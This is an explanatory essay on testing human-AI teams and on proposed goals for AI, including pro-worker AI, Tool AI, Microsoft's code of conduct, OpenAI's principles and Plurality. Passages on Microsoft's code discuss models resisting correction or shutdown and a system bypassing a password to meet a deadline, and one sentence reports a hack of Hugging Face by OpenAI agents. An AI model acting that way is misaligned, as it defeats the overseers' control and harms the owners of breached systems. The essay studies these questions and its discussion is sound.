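*CentaurEval* (2025) looks for this kind of advantage in programming by including tasks that neither people nor AI can do well alone. This is a good way to compare models as partners, but it can't show how common such tasks are, because the designers chose them for being hard to do alone.

Choosing aims is harder to test because a benchmark normally fixes the aim in advance. *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (Kehler, Page and colleagues, 2025) argues that people must specify human ends, since an AI cannot find an answer if it does not know the question. A test could have one AI draft a contract by guessing the client's aims and another draft it with a lawyer to discuss them, then let the client judge whether each contract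 was what they wanted. If the AI without the lawyer did better, the lawyer would no longer be needed to interpret the client, but the client would still have the right to decide what to sign.

Likewise, a test can show whether the person responsible for a contract is able to answer for it, though no score for the contract can show who ought to be responsible. Testers could put errors in the AI's drafts and count how many the lawyer caught. A lawyer who signed every faulty draft would be legally responsible but have little real control. Clients could sue that lawyer but would otherwise have little protection.

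### Cost, repeatability and skill

Testing people is slow and expensive. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 82 and 85 per cent by the usual statistical standard, testers would need about 2,400 answers from teams and as many from the AI alone. They would need more if each person answered several questions, because one person's answers tend to be similar. They would also have to recruit people again for each new model. Riedl and Weidmann published in November 2026, but their data came from GPT-4o, which was released in 2024.

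Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing test platforms, recruiting participants online and using AI models as stand-ins for people in early tests. They accept that these stand-ins probably understate people's biases, tiredness and variety. Those traits are among the main reasons to test with people, so a simulated lawyer who never tires of checking contracts could make a drafting system look much safer than it is.

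Results can also vary with who takes part. Riedl and Weidmann found that skill at working with AI was only moderately related to skill at working alone. People whose messages took account of what the AI knew did better with it but no better alone. A firm that trained its lawyers to use the software could get quite different results from a firm that did not. Researchers who test teams need to choose the human baseline carefully, as they must in contests between people and machines, and to report how experienced the participants were with AI.

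Kulveit and colleagues propose a first benchmark that uses real problems from open-source software. Some programmers would work alone, some alongside an AI, and some would hand work to an AI and review it later. An AI would also work by itself. Programmers who used AI would solve a separate set of problems without help before and after, to see whether their own skill had changed. Those who worked alone should solve these problems too, since anyone may improve with practice.

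How people use AI may affect their skill. Kulveit and colleagues describe research on creative work in which non-experts came closer to expert quality when AI commented on their drafts. When AI wrote the first draft, experts' work got worse because they stayed too close to it. A test lasting one afternoon could detect these effects but would miss a slow loss of skill over several years.

Such a loss could make the AI look better. If the lawyer's score without help fell from 70 to 64 per cent while the team's stayed at 82, the augmentation gain would rise from 12 points to 18, although the clients' contracts would be no better. Testers can avoid this mistake by comparing the team with lawyers who have kept working without AI, though such lawyers may become hard to find.

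## What other goals have been proposed for AI?

Team scores can show how much a lawyer achieves with a drafting system, but someone still has to decide what the system is for. Economists, campaigners and AI companies have suggested goals other than outperforming people. Four questions help judge their proposals: what is the goal, how would anyone know it had not been met, who decides, and does the proposal really drop the comparison with humans?

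### Making workers' skills more valuable

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue for AI that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They illustrate this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The Automator gives such complete instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" could service a plane, so airlines would stop paying for a mechanic's knowledge. The Assistant suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics, who can then deal with harder faults. Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft.

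Only Liftoff is unambiguously pro-worker by their definition. It creates demand for new expertise in a field where almost nobody works yet, so no workers lose out. The Assistant is a mixed case because it also helps beginners compete with experienced mechanics.

Gans argues in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the definition of pro-worker AI contains a paradox. Expertise is well paid partly because it is scarce, so a tool that expands many workers' capabilities may make those capabilities less valuable. Education has the same effect. People who could read and write did very well when few others could, and they lost that advantage when everyone went to school, but nobody calls universal education bad for workers.

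Gans is right that the two halves of the definition conflict. They are compatible only in a new field, until it fills with workers. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that today's spacecraft trainees will eventually face competition from newcomers with even better tools. A simpler goal, such as raising the pay of the worst-paid workers, would avoid this conflict.

Some of the tools they describe already exist. Schneider Electric has an assistant that suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports, and engineers who use it reportedly finish their reports in half the time. In 2024, a Chinese delivery platform added a chatbot that makes phone calls for workers with hearing impairments. These workers had been getting more bad reviews than other workers with similar experience. The chatbot closed that gap, and the hearing-impaired workers then did better than the others.

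To show that a tool had failed, researchers would have to find that workers' expertise lost value or their pay fell after employers adopted it. Acemoglu and colleagues have no data on how the Schneider tool affects wages, so even their own example is a prediction. The effect may also depend on the employer. Acemoglu and colleagues compare an assistant that guides cleaners through their work with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the two use much the same technology and differ in whether the employer wants to support or reduce workers' independence.

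Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms may pass over pro-worker tools even when the tools would raise productivity, because managers care about who gets the money as well as how much there is. Suppose a firm's workers produce $100,000 a week and receive $60,000 of it, because the firm depends on what they know. If a machine reduced output to $90,000 after its own costs but let the firm cut pay to $40,000, the owners' share would rise from $40,000 to $50,000 even though the firm had become less productive. They cite evidence that firms do aim automation at jobs where workers earn more than they could elsewhere. They also blame an ideology in computer science that treats AGI as the highest goal.

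They suggest nine policies. Governments could use their purchasing to support AI for nurses and teachers, hire their own AI experts, and fund research through grants and competitive prizes. Governments could also tax hiring and software equally, enforce competition law, give workers a voice, protect the expertise that companies use to train AI, and relax occupational licensing.

Gans objects that none of these proposals clearly follows from a market failure that discourages particular kinds of AI. That seems too harsh on the tax proposal, since a tax system that favours software over staff would distort firms' choices in this way. His objection is fairer to the licensing proposal. If nurse practitioners using AI could do more of a doctor's work, they and their patients would probably gain, but doctors' expertise would become less scarce, which is a loss by the proposal's own definition.

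The proposal mostly drops the comparison with humans. Its measure of a tool is the effect on workers' skills and pay, so outperforming a mechanic doesn't count in a machine's favor.

### Keeping people in control

Anthony Aguirre warns against combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He wants companies to build what he calls Tool AI instead. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines Tool AI as AI that enhances human capabilities by combining "human-competitive general-purpose AI, narrow AI, and guaranteed control".

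At the law firm, a Tool AI might draft any kind of contract but be unable to send one until a lawyer approved it. The firm could remove that step in an afternoon, giving the same model much more autonomy, so rules for Tool AI would have to cover customers as well as developers. The proposal's standard of guaranteed control is also very high, because no number of successful tests could prove that it had been met, while a single system that its operator could not stop would disprove it.

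Aguirre still compares AI with humans, although he argues in the same chapter that there is no such thing as "human level". He keeps labels such as "human-competitive" because they roughly mark the points at which AI's effects on society change. His table defines that label as average human performance, sometimes better, and gives OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as examples. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so a strict reading would exclude many systems that people now use as tools.

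Microsoft proposes building AI that can surpass human ability but stays under human control. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience*. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* summarises his aim as a superintelligence that is subordinate, controllable and not "unbounded". He planned three main uses: a personal companion, help with health care, and scientific breakthroughs in clean energy.

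Suleyman also set three limits in an interview with the news site Semafor. Briefly's *Microsoft's superintelligence plan puts people first* lists them: the system must not have total autonomy, improve itself or set its own goals. None of these restricts how broad or clever the system may be. Aguirre and Suleyman therefore agree about autonomy but disagree about whether people could keep control of a system that far exceeds them.

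Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that a model must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. Any breach counts as a failure, even if the model completes its task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, if a law firm's system could meet a deadline only by getting around a password, it should miss the deadline.

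Human control is easier to test than most goals for AI. Testers can order a model to stop mid-task, many times and in many settings, and count how often it complies. It would be harder to test whether Microsoft's AI serves humanity, because "human control" doesn't specify which humans. For example, an employer might tell the system to record how long each worker spends at lunch, and the workers might tell it to stop.

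Microsoft consulted experts and then asked the public for comments over six weeks, but the company makes the final decision. It asked, among other things, how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state. The draft takes a firmer position on consciousness, stating that Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejecting the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. Anthropic's constitution for Claude instead describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain. Including Microsoft's claim in a code is not evidence that it is true, but the rule about shutdown does not depend on it.

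Microsoft's goal of superintelligence is also defined by comparison with humans, because it means going far beyond them. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, quote Suleyman's description of AGI as the point where AI can "match human performance at all tasks" and observe that Microsoft treats AGI as a stage on the way to something else.

### Sharing the benefits of AGI

OpenAI has kept its mission of AGI that benefits everyone, but changed what it emphasises. A statement Altman published in April 2026 sets out five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Resilience means that society as a whole must prepare for new risks, for example by developing defences against any new pathogen, and adaptability means that OpenAI expects to change its views.

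OpenAI's 2018 charter dealt mainly with safety, long-term risks and the responsible development of AGI, according to heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The newer document presents AI more as a tool that is already changing society, and gives more space to who holds power and who gets the money. heise notes that OpenAI has become one of the most powerful companies in the industry, so critics could read its promise to resist concentrated power as a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation.

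Altman writes that AI can help people "be happier and more fulfilled", but does not explain how OpenAI would find out if it had made them less so. His closest thing to a test is that users should reliably be able to accomplish increasingly valuable tasks. OpenAI could measure that, but almost any successful software company would pass it too. He also reasonably admits that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, so a loss of empowerment would not by itself show that the company had abandoned its principles.

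OpenAI's principles call for democratic processes, so that AI laboratories do not make all the key decisions themselves. They do not specify which decisions OpenAI would hand over, or to what body. OpenAI promises instead to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change.

The principles omit the charter's phrase about outperforming humans, but they still imply the comparison because they use the term AGI without redefining it. A reader who wanted to know what Altman meant by AGI would probably look it up in the charter.

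### Groups of people and machines

Other proposals concern what people can do together. In generative collective intelligence, a framework from Kehler and colleagues, AI takes part in a group's discussion and also collects and organises what the group works out. They hope to use it for problems such as adapting to climate change and reforming health care.

They build on a method that the psychologist Louis Thurstone developed in 1927, which turns comparisons into scores. Suppose ten people compare three handles for a spatula, two at a time. Seven prefer A to B, six prefer A to C, and eight prefer B to C. The method finds the scores that would make these choices most likely, and gives A roughly a half, B a third and C a sixth. The group can then see both the order of the handles and how strongly it prefers each one, and can update the scores as more people vote.

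Such scores can hide a serious objection. If the four people who preferred C to A have arthritis and cannot grip A, the method still gives A the highest score. Whoever chooses the participants and the options also has a lot of influence over the result. Researchers could test whether the framework had failed by comparing groups that used it with similar groups that did not.

Kehler and colleagues want to stop treating AI as a rival, but they still divide the work between people and machines by what each does better, assigning creativity and wisdom to people, and computation and the organisation of knowledge to machines. That division seemed easier to defend in 2025 than it does after the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. Their argument that people should choose the goals doesn't depend on this division.

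Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, takes a model from ecology, as Licklider did with the fig tree and its insect. Its goal is "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI systems develop together and both benefit, under institutions that keep the relationship reciprocal, reversible, psychologically safe and legitimate. Chakraborty thinks obedience is too simple a goal because people's instructions are often incomplete and conflicting. That is a fair criticism of Microsoft's code, which would need a way to choose between the employer and the workers.

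Chakraborty models the physical, psychological and social sides of coexistence with equations, then simulates what happens under different amounts of governance. With suitable governance, people and AI both do well and neither dominates. With too little or too much, one side may dominate, both may get stuck in an arrangement that brings little benefit, or development may stall. But the equations already include the assumption that governance stabilises the relationship, so the simulations mainly show what follows from that assumption and cannot show how much governance a real country needs.

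The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, wrote *Plurality* (2024) with many contributors. They want technology to help people cooperate across their differences. One of their main examples is Polis, software where people can post short statements and vote on one another's but can't reply. It groups people who vote alike and highlights statements that win support in every group, so participants gain attention by finding common ground.

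In 2015, a Taiwanese project called vTaiwan used Polis software in a dispute over Uber. The government drew on the results when it wrote new rules for ride-hailing, though it was free to ignore them. Plurality involves no comparison with humans, because people can use the software without knowing whether it is smarter than the voters. It therefore gives a laboratory little guidance about how capable its next model should be.

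### Seven proposals, four questions

| Proposal | Goal | Sign of failure | Who decides | Drops the human comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-worker AI | Make human skills more valuable | Workers' expertise or pay loses value | Employers and developers, influenced by public spending and law | Mostly |
| Tool AI | Useful tools under guaranteed control | An operator cannot stop a system | Developers and customers, within the law | No, its tools are "human-competitive" |
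| Humanist superintelligence | Superhuman ability under human control | A model resists shutdown or breaks the code | Microsoft, after consultation | No |
| OpenAI's 2026 principles | AGI that benefits everyone | None specified | OpenAI, which calls for democratic processes | Only in the wording |
| Generative collective intelligence | Groups that solve problems better | Groups do no better with it than without it | The participants, and whoever chooses them | Partly |
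| Conditional mutualism | People and AI both benefit | Domination, lock-in or stalled development | Institutions, not yet specified | Yes |
| Plurality | Cooperation across differences | No common ground, or officials ignore it | The public and its government | Yes |

### Measuring benefit

A grader can compare two slide decks in about an hour, but finding out whether a tool has made people better off may take years. Suppose an AI system lets a large firm's 200 paralegals do work that once required a lawyer. Each paralegal's pay rises by $5,000 a year, and the pay of 50 lawyers falls by $20,000 each, so the gains and losses both total $1 million. The system is then pro-worker only if a dollar matters more to a paralegal than to a lawyer, which wage data can't show.

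Even the wage changes would be hard to attribute to the AI, as changes in young workers' employment have been. Happiness and fulfilment, which Altman includes, have more causes and are measured less reliably.

Supporters can reply that they don't have to measure flourishing as a whole. The Chinese delivery platform measured customer reviews, and Microsoft's testers could count refusals to shut down. These outcomes are narrow, but they clearly matter to the people concerned. As with benchmarks, though, a company might improve the outcome it measures and neglect others, such as delivery workers' pay.

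### Have the goals changed anything?

Companies can adopt a new goal without changing what they build. Altman attributes OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, which he admits look odd given its revenue, to a belief in universal prosperity. A company that wanted only to build AGI before its rivals would buy the same computers. Fletcher and Khan describe definitions of AGI as political instruments that companies use to draw attention to some abilities and justify their existing business models, and companies can use statements of principle in the same way.

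Few products show the influence of these goals so far. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an AI search tool at the US patent office, which nearly 80 per cent of examiners had tried, along with related features, by June 2024. The tool shows that such products are practical, but the office began introducing it in 2021, long before their paper appeared, so it isn't evidence that the idea of pro-worker AI can persuade anyone to build one.

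Microsoft has backed its slogan with a team and a detailed code. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page code is meant to guide the development of models from 2027. Suleyman told Reuters that Microsoft would use it in training after the consultation. Until then, nobody can compare models trained with and without the code. The team may also have had a commercial purpose, because Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI had worsened and it needed strong models of its own.

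There is better evidence that governments can change which technology people use. In 2009, Congress offered American hospitals money to adopt electronic health records and set penalties for those that did not. About 10 per cent of hospitals had them then, and nearly all did within a decade. Acemoglu and colleagues think public money could steer AI in the same way, since government programmes fund 43 per cent of American spending on health care and 92 per cent of spending on schools. The health records are a good precedent for getting a technology adopted but a weaker one for improving jobs, which would depend on what the government asked suppliers to build.

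### If a rival does not hold back

A company that limits its AI may lose customers to one that does not. If Microsoft's model stops at a password and a competitor's model finds a way around it, some customers will prefer the competitor's. A promise by one company also does little to slow the others. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025) reports that Suleyman promised in December 2025 not to continue developing a system with "the potential to run away from us", and that he called this a novel position in the industry.

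OpenAI addressed this problem in its charter by promising that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help. The 2026 principles do not repeat the promise. Altman writes instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not say what would start such a period, or what OpenAI would do if the others refused to cooperate.

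Suleyman also said it was time for the laboratories to coordinate, and called the July hack of Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents "a warning shot". Aguirre would rather change the law, for example by imposing strict liability. A law has the advantage of binding even companies that disagree with it, though only where courts can reach them.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that helping workers need not mean holding back. An automated system, such as a spreadsheet, has to be nearly flawless to be useful, but a tool for experts, such as a stethoscope, can help even if it makes mistakes. Companies could therefore sell AI for nurses and electricians long before they could safely replace them. This is a good argument while machines are unreliable, but it weakens as they improve and would fail for a machine that rarely needed an expert to correct it.

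They reply that it would be foolish to treat the arrival of such a machine as certain. People can use the prospect of AGI to argue against almost any other long-term investment, including a worker's own training. The experts surveyed in spring 2026 gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, if it comes this century. A nurse who qualified this year would have 24 years of work before then, long enough to benefit from better tools.

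Hennis (2026) points out in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that Microsoft's code applies to the models it makes itself and not to those it hosts for other companies. A customer who finds Microsoft's own model too cautious can rent a less cautious one from Microsoft. This also reduces the business Microsoft loses by restraining its own models.
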